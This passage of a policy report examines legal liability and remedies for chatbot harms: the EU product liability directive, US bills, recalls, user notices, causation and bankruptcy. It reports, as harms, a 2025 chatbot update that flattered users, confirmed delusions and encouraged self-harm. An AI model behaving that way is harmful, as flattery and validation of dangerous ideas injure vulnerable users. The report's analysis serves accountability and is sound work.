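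Rules from 1985 still govern harm from earlier products, so the new directive does not cover people whom GPT-4o harmed in 2025. It can be hard to determine when hosted software was placed on the market. The directive's preamble treats a product as new from the date of any update that substantially modifies it. A chatbot that has been on sale for years could therefore come under the new rules the next time its maker substantially changes the model.

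The directive treats software as a product no matter how the company supplies it. In Germany this will cover apps, cloud services and AI systems, as Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Free software developed or supplied outside a business is exempt. If a business builds an app on a free model and the app injures someone, the injured person can sue that business.

It is unclear whether the directive covers a chatbot's wrong answers, because its preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot's reply is like that column. An injured user could respond, as plaintiffs can in America, that the fault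 lies in how the company trained the system, not in one mistaken sentence.

Claimants can recover damages for psychological injury if doctors recognise it as a medical condition. The delusional disorder that Allan Brooks alleges in his American lawsuit could qualify, but embarrassment at having believed a chatbot would not. A woman depicted in one of Grok's images could claim for a diagnosed anxiety disorder, though not for invasion of privacy alone.

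The directive also covers damage to property, unless people use it only for work, and the loss of data that they never use for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive does not cover purely financial losses. It would therefore not help a business that lost a contract because of bad code, or a man who lost his job over an invented criminal record.

According to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply a safety update while it still controls the software. This rule fits hosted chatbots because their makers keep control throughout. A company cannot use its terms of service to exclude or limit this liability to an injured person.

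### Evidence, presumptions and the weight of a rollback

The claimant must still prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. In a case like the April 2025 update, the claimant might ask for test results, staff warnings and records of how the company combined its reward signals.

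Courts must presume that a product is defective in any of these situations:

- the company fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to produce;
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred;
- an obvious malfunction causes the harm during reasonably foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. This rule suits large language models because even their makers cannot fully explain a particular answer. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that might make the rule even easier to use.

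The company can rebut each presumption. If a European family brought a case like the Raines', OpenAI could still cite the user's earlier suicidal thoughts to dispute the cause of his death.

A withdrawal also often carries more weight in European courts than in American ones. European judges deciding whether a product was defective must consider any recall or other safety measure by a regulator or the company. A rollback would probably qualify if the company made it for safety reasons. A safety rollback does not prove a defect by itself, and neither does the later release of a better product, so replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 would be weak evidence without some sign that GPT-4o was unsafe.

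This might make companies reluctant to withdraw a faulty version, and the American limits on such evidence are meant to address that concern. Under the directive, though, a European company has little to gain by waiting, because if it leaves a dangerous version running, it can be liable for failing to update it and will probably injure more people.

Many countries also let a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Reed Smith reports that Germany is keeping this defence and that Finland will continue to exclude it. The defence would not help much if a model's defect was flattery, because Anthropic developed a test for that in 2022.

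### Which countries have enacted the directive

All 27 member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and several will probably miss the deadline. Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished by August, according to Reed Smith. The Netherlands and Slovakia had bills in parliament that month, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, and the law takes effect on 9 December. As of 4 December, Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament, as Januschewsky notes.

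These delays matter because a person generally cannot rely directly on a directive against a private company. From 9 December, a German hurt by a newly released chatbot can rely on the new presumptions. An Austrian hurt by the same chatbot may have to use the old law, although Austrian courts must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can. If that is not enough, the Austrian might have to seek compensation from the state for its delay.

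## Proposals for recalls, notice and compensation

Europe's new liability rules will help some injured people sue, but they do not require a chatbot company to warn everyone who used a faulty version. Researchers, campaigners and American legislators have proposed ways to fill this and other gaps. Most of their proposals would make it easier to sue for compensation, and few deal with notice.

### How often people receive compensation

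*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) sorts the responses to 1,060 AI incidents into ten kinds. The incidents come from AIAAIC, a public repository that volunteers maintain. Those responsible made a public statement in 541 incidents (51%). Content was removed or a product recalled in 121 (11%), and a product or feature was discontinued in 47 (4%). People who had been harmed received money or another material remedy in 65 (6%).

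Removals and recalls were almost twice as common as compensation, though the totals do not show how often the two occurred together. Xiao and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a withdrawal counts as a remedy. Their summary table lists removals and recalls under "reform", but their text discusses them under "remedy".

The researchers developed their categories by hand from 200 incidents, then used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to code the full set. When they checked its coding against human coding, it was correct for about 87% of the responses. That is accurate enough for common responses but leaves a lot of doubt about rare ones, such as compensation. If the model wrongly reported compensation in 3% of the roughly 1,000 incidents without any, about 30 of the 65 cases it reported would be false. It may also have missed some real cases.

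The repository relies mainly on news reports, so it overrepresents prominent cases and misses private settlements. It also covers far more than chatbots, including car crashes and a dispute over delivery drivers' tips. Some incidents may have injured nobody, so the study cannot show what share of the people who deserved compensation received it. It does support the narrower conclusion that companies comment on AI incidents far more often than they are known to pay compensation.

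### Planning a recall in advance

The AI ethicist Alessio Tartaro argued in 2023 that companies should recall an AI system only as a last resort. He defined a recall as any action that stops people from using a faulty system, temporarily or permanently. He then drafted guidance on how to carry one out, *Recall and Withdrawal of AI systems*, which he adapted from ISO 10393, an international guideline for suppliers of consumer goods. StandICT, a European project on technical standards, has published the guidance.

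Under the draft, an organisation would decide in advance what triggers a recall and who can order one, and would rehearse the process. It would keep records to trace every copy in use and the users affected. Its notice would explain the reason for the recall, what people should do and where to get help. It could carry out the recall by rollback, patch or remote deactivation, and would then check how many people it had reached.

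The tracing and the notice are the most useful additions to the earlier "deployment corrections" framework. OpenAI could have followed both parts of the draft in April 2025, since it knew which accounts had been active. Tartaro also proposes that organisations tell affected users about a potential problem before finishing the investigation. This would warn people early but also produce false alarms. The guidance is voluntary and does not provide for refunds or compensation.

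### What courts could order

*Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper et al., 2026) reviews nearly 100 past remedies to advise on lawsuits against social media and chatbot companies. The remedies include FTC orders and settlements with tobacco companies, carmakers and the e-cigarette maker JUUL. The paper concludes that damages alone did not change entrenched business practices and that courts should also order changes in conduct. A company can often absorb a large payment. For example, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers and endangering children, less than its average daily revenue.

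They recommend combining three kinds of order.

- Harm prevention changes the product. A court could ban an unsafe feature, including a training choice that makes a chatbot more sycophantic, or require a safer default setting.
- Harm mitigation gives users tools, such as a reporting system with deadlines, a way to escalate serious cases and a reply to the person who complained.
- Governance changes how the company makes decisions. It could involve an independent monitor, access for outside researchers, and experiments that keep some users off new features to measure those features' effects.

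Such a reporting system might have helped Allan Brooks, who told OpenAI that ChatGPT had harmed him and received largely generic replies. But Chapman and colleagues expect prevention to help more, because few people use optional safety tools and most keep the default settings. They advise against relying on users' consent, since people stop reading frequent requests, or on staff training, which has not been shown to improve product design.

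Tech Justice Law, one of the three organisations behind the framework, represents people suing OpenAI, so the framework is best read as advice from one side. It concentrates on future conduct. Its main list of remedies does not include notifying people who used a faulty version, and it leaves the amount of any damages to be decided case by case.

### Bills that would treat AI as a product

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would make AI systems products under federal law. People could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. OpenAI could no longer defeat such a claim by arguing that ChatGPT is a service. The terms of use could not waive these rights.

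The bill's broad definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury and emotional distress. The bill could therefore help in cases that product liability usually doesn't cover, such as when a chatbot falsely accuses a man of a crime or a business loses money because of bad code. National Law Review notes that the bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier, which raises concerns about fairness to companies. People harmed by GPT-4o might benefit if they sued within the bill's four-year limit.

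Some of the bill's wording suits physical goods better than chatbots. In a failure-to-warn case, the plaintiff would have to prove what the developer knew, or should have foreseen, when the product "left the developer's control", but a hosted chatbot never does. A court might treat each conversation as a new supply, though the bill does not specify this. The bill also creates no duty to recall a faulty version or notify its users.

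The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* in July 2026 as a model for state legislatures. The proposed act fits hosted services better because it treats a powerful AI model as a product even when the company delivers it as a service. It does not require recalls either, but a slow withdrawal could count against the company, because a court deciding whether a model was defective would consider whether the company had monitored it, accepted reports of harm, and updated or withdrawn it in time.

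Developers would also have to keep test results, incident reports and logs of the model's behaviour for at least six years after release. If they could not produce the records, the court could assume the missing material was unfavourable to them. This would help people injured by a version the company had since replaced. But the bill does not list the model's weights among the records, so an expert might have the logs and still be unable to test the version. Requiring companies to keep the weights of withdrawn versions would fix this at little cost.

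The model bill also covers published weights. The original developer would remain responsible unless the harm came from a change that someone else made to the model and that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen. Ordinary fine-tuning would not count as such a change. Google would therefore find it hard to blame app developers for a fault in Gemma, although the smallest Gemma models might not be capable enough for the bill to cover them.

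Congress received more proposals in autumn 2026. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would remove some obstacles to third parties suing AI developers. This could help people such as those shown in Grok's sexual images, who had no contract with its developer. On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with civil and criminal penalties, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

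These bills face political resistance. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's support for new AI regulation as at odds with much of his own party and the White House. Senate negotiators were discussing a broader bill in September. One idea would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

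Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft Senate bill would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. Depending on the final wording, it could prevent states from adopting the Future of Life Institute's proposal. People harmed by a chatbot could then lose a route to compensation, while the new federal power would mainly target catastrophes.

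### A malfunction rule for negligence

Judges could make some of these changes without new legislation. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes a new rule for negligence cases. A plaintiff normally has to produce evidence that the company was careless, such as skipped tests or ignored warnings. Under the proposed rule, proof that the model had clearly malfunctioned would be enough to put the question of carelessness before a jury.

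He suggests defining a malfunction either as behavior that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, or as a violation of a clear safety expectation that users or other people hold. Encouraging a user to kill himself or confirming a user's obvious delusion that his family wants to murder him would qualify under either definition. Praising a silly business idea probably would not. The rule would therefore apply to the worst replies from the April 2025 update without making OpenAI liable for every flattering reply.

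The rule resembles the old doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may infer that somebody inside was careless. The warehouse company can still try to persuade the jury that it took reasonable care.

Ramakrishnan argues that plaintiffs need this help because most of the experts who could explain a model's faults work for AI companies, used to work for them or depend on them for access. His rule would also apply whether or not a court considered a chatbot a product. But it would help only with proving carelessness, so the plaintiff would still have to show that the malfunction caused the harm.

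### A notice about the April 2025 update

None of the bills would have made OpenAI notify people who used its flattering update, but it is possible to estimate roughly how many people different notices would have reached. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the same rates held in April:

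500,000,000 × 0.15% = 750,000 people

500,000,000 × 0.07% = 350,000 people

Some people may belong to both groups, so a notice to everyone in either group would have reached between 750,000 and 1.1 million people.

This is only an illustration, because OpenAI estimated the rates six months later, when most people were using a different model, and some of the 500 million may not have used the update in the few days it was available. The result also counts everyone who showed signs of a crisis, whether or not the update had harmed them. Many would have been in crisis anyway, and someone who had quit a job on ChatGPT's advice might show no such signs.

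OpenAI would also have had trouble identifying the right people, because even an accurate test produces many false alarms when used to find something rare. To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose one million users were in crisis, and its software correctly flagged 90% of them but wrongly flagged 0.5% of everyone else. It would flag 900,000 people in crisis and about 2.5 million who were not, so nearly three in four notices would go to the wrong person.

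The table compares this approach with two alternatives.

| Who gets the notice | People reached | What OpenAI must examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who used the update | Up to 500 million | Dates of use | Most received nothing worse than a silly compliment |
| Users who showed signs of crisis | 750,000 to 1.1 million, plus false alarms | The content of everyone's chats | Misses other harm and invades privacy |
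| Users who ask for a check of their chats | Unknown | Only the chats they choose | People who believe the flattery may not ask |

Targeted notices would seriously intrude on users' privacy because OpenAI would have to search everyone's chats for signs of mental illness and link the results to named accounts. OpenAI could produce its October estimate, by contrast, from a sample of conversations without contacting anyone in it. A hacker could steal the list of flagged accounts, or a court could order OpenAI to hand it over. A notice that implied a mental health crisis could also expose someone who shares a phone with a partner or parent.

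A short notice to everyone would therefore have been the better choice. OpenAI could have displayed it beside conversations from the days the flawed version was live, explaining that the version had sometimes agreed with false or dangerous ideas and advising people to reconsider decisions about their health, money or relationships. The notice could also have linked to sources of help and offered to recheck any conversation the user selected. Staff could have written individually to people who had already reported serious harm, since they had chosen to describe their conversations to the company.

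Such a notice could be worthwhile even if most people ignored it. If only 1% of 500 million people read it and reviewed their old conversations, that would be five million people. Chapman and colleagues found that users pay little attention to frequent requests for consent, and people would soon ignore a company's warnings too if it sent one about every small fault. Companies could reserve notices for serious faults, much as the FDA separates dangerous medical device recalls from minor ones.

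The notice might also alarm people, or convince someone with a delusion that OpenAI was hiding the truth. The company could reduce this risk by testing the wording with psychiatrists and former users before sending it. Sending no notice is also risky, because the original reply remains in the user's history and may still seem like good advice.

### Would liability make companies less honest?

Ramakrishnan supports negligence liability but thinks it gives companies a reason not to look for harm. A company that investigates a fault may create evidence that its model injured people, and a jury may also award punitive damages if the company knew of the danger. Fear of liability could also discourage a candid postmortem. A company's lawyers might prefer that it publish a model's weights, because victims would find it harder to prove which copy an attacker had used.

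Even under strict liability, companies would want to avoid producing evidence that their model had caused harm, and evidence of fault could still increase the damages.

Sharkey (2024) argues in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that lawsuits bring out more information. She compares AI to medicines, which can have side effects that appear only after many different people have taken them. The manufacturer learns of these before the regulator does, and the threat of a lawsuit encourages it to keep testing and to warn patients promptly. Lawsuits also let lawyers obtain internal documents that a company would not otherwise publish.

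The experience so far gives some support to both. Lawyers for Adam Raine's family quoted OpenAI's statement about the April 2025 update against the company, which may make other companies more cautious. But in September 2026, when it already faced dozens of lawsuits, OpenAI still published six reports on its models' misbehaviour, though it chose which cases to publish.

Legislators could make it more expensive for companies to stay silent about harm. Ramakrishnan suggests that a company that injures someone should pay extra damages if it failed to discover and disclose the harm or did not hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and senior managers might have to pay personally if the company had not hired such investigators. He doubts that these penalties would be enough, and wants a regulator or other independent experts to check companies' work before anyone is hurt.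 Sharkey also favours combining lawsuits with regulation.

The fear that liability would delay rollbacks is less convincing because leaving a dangerous product in use invites more lawsuits, as the court reasoned in *Ault*. It is more convincing for mild faults that customers like, such as GPT-4o's remaining flattery.

Aviation offers a way to protect honest reporting without depriving injured people of compensation. American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not penalise an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. Federal investigators publish their conclusions after an accident, but lawyers cannot use the official report as evidence in a damages case.

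Passengers can still sue. Under the Montreal Convention, which covers most international flights, an airline must pay proven damages, up to roughly $200,000, for a passenger's death or injury in an accident, even if it was not at fault. Airlines therefore have both protected reporting and strong liability.

A similar system for AI could let employees report faults confidentially to an independent body. Courts could exclude that body's findings from damages cases but still admit the company's test results, logs and internal warnings. Staff who felt uneasy about the April 2025 update could then have reported their concerns without creating a document for plaintiffs to quote. The protection should not extend to a company that conceals harm, as Cruise did when it hid that its car had dragged a pedestrian, even though the law required a report.

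### Can anyone prove that a chatbot caused the harm?

Chatbot companies can nearly always name another possible cause of the harm, such as earlier mental illness, a family crisis or the user's own choice. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must also show that the harm would not have happened without the company's carelessness. For example, a family suing OpenAI for failing to run a test would have to show that the test would have found the fault and that OpenAI would then have changed or withheld the model. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that this is so difficult to prove with opaque AI models that courts should impose strict liability.

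Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax such requirements when enforcing them would defeat a whole group of deserving claims. In many failure-to-warn cases, a court presumes that the person would have followed an adequate warning. Courts also made it easier for people with cancer to sue asbestos manufacturers, even though the victims often could not prove whose fibres had made them ill. When the evidence of carelessness is strong, a judge may let a jury decide the cause on weaker evidence.

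This approach could help the Raines, who say they would have supervised their son if OpenAI had warned them. But it increases the risk that a company pays for a death it did not cause. A court could reduce that risk by requiring evidence from the conversations, such as messages shortly before the death in which the model discouraged the user from seeking help.

The AI LEAD Act would let a jury infer a defect if the incident was "of a kind that ordinarily occurs" because of a defect. The rule's effect would depend on how the court described the incident. Describing it as a suicide would favour OpenAI, because suicide ordinarily has causes other than a faulty chatbot. The family would benefit if the court instead described it as a conversation in which a chatbot offered to write a child's suicide note, since a chatbot that does this almost certainly has a defect.

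A company can notify users, correct a false statement or keep a withdrawn version for testing without deciding whether the model harmed a particular person. These remedies may help people whose injuries are hard to trace more than a right to sue would.

### Small companies and free speech

Large companies can afford lawyers, long-term records and independent audits more easily than small ones. The AI LEAD Act applies to developers of any size and counts anyone who designs or codes an AI system as a developer, even if the system is for personal use. The Future of Life Institute's bill is narrower, covering developers that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, a threshold that states could change, and anyone who develops a sufficiently capable model with less computing.

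Small businesses that build on other companies' models may face the greatest risk. Under the model bill, an injured person could collect the full damages from any company whose conduct contributed to the harm. That company would then have to recover the other companies' shares from them. The bill would give small firms some protection by voiding contracts that make them cover the original developer's liability.

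Legislators could reduce the burden by matching each duty to a company's size and control. A notice inside an app costs little, so even a small company could send one. Keeping detailed logs for six years would cost more, so legislators could limit that duty to companies with large revenues or many users. Damages should not depend on size in the same way, because an injury is just as serious when a small company causes it.

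AI companies also object that chatbot replies are protected speech, as Character.AI's maker argued in *Garcia*. Chapman and colleagues report that courts are increasingly letting cases against social media and chatbot companies continue despite this defence. The AI LEAD Act states that it does not affect expressive speech, but Congress cannot settle the constitutional question with such a statement.

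The strength of the objection depends on the remedy. American courts often let governments require companies to disclose plain facts about their products, so a notice that a version had been withdrawn for encouraging delusions should be relatively safe. A court could also order a company to test for sycophancy without dictating the model's opinions. An order to withdraw a model because officials disliked its political answers would be much harder to defend. The Future of Life Institute's bill is more open to the objection than a rule about training or testing, because it treats harmful outputs as part of the product.

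### Who pays if the company fails?

A successful claim is worth little if the company has no money. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. In early December a buyer bid just over $32 million for its platform, as the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. The sale still needed court approval.

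In January 2026, before the bankruptcy, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and several similar cases. They did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much each company paid. Families who received their money before the bankruptcy are probably much better off than those who had not yet settled.

In an American bankruptcy, secured lenders and the costs of the process generally come first. People with injury claims usually share what remains with other unsecured creditors. If $20 million remained and these creditors were owed $200 million, each would receive 10 cents on the dollar, so a family awarded $5 million would get $500,000. Character.AI's figures may be very different. The buyer of a bankrupt company's assets can often acquire them free of old claims, so a new owner could keep running the chatbot without paying the people it has already harmed.

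A bankruptcy can also affect the evidence. Character.AI says that users' data will move to the buyer, except data from accounts of people under 18. That protects children's privacy, but the excluded conversations may be essential to their families' claims. A court should therefore have the relevant records securely preserved before the company deletes them.

A solvent partner can improve an injured person's chance of compensation. In *Garcia*, Google was also a defendant, so the family was not relying on Character.AI alone. The AI LEAD Act would let an injured person sue a company that deployed an AI system if the developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. This provision could help someone injured by an app built on a failed company's model. It would not have helped most Character.AI users, because Character.AI developed and operated its own app. It could also leave a small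 business paying for a fault it did not create and could not repair.

The possibility of bankruptcy also weakens a company's reasons to be careful. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. It can spend $50 million on safety and face a 0.5% risk of that disaster, or spend $200 million and reduce the risk to 0.1%. The extra $150 million would prevent an average of $800 million in damage (0.4% of $200 billion). But the company cannot lose more than its $5 billion, so under strict liability the extra spending would save it only $20 million on average.

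This is one reason he prefers negligence, under which a company that spends the extra money is more likely to owe nothing. Neither rule works well once a company is close to failure, because the company may take further risks to try to earn enough to survive.

Compulsory insurance would provide money that a company's other creditors could not easily claim. An insurer might charge more for a model that had not been tested for sycophancy, or require a plan for withdrawing it. But a single faulty version can affect hundreds of millions of people at once, whereas car insurers can expect accidents to be spread over time. An insurer would probably cap its payments and exclude harm the company knew about. Insurance is therefore better suited to individual injuries than to a fault that harms a large share of users.

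A compensation fund could pay people without making them prove a particular company was careless. The United States has run such a programme for vaccine injuries since 1988 and finances it with a tax on vaccines. For listed injuries that begin within a set time after vaccination, the programme presumes the vaccine was the cause. A levy of 10 cents a year for each of 500 million chatbot users would raise $50 million a year, enough for 500 awards of $100,000.

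There isn't enough medical evidence to make a similar list for chatbots. Researchers can compare how often an illness occurs in vaccinated and unvaccinated people, but nobody has established how often a particular chatbot version causes delusions or suicide. A fund could begin with cases where the conversation contains strong evidence, such as explicit encouragement of self-harm, and pay for treatment soon after a claim. It should charge companies with worse records more, and recover its payments from any company later found at fault, so that companies still have an incentive to make models safer.
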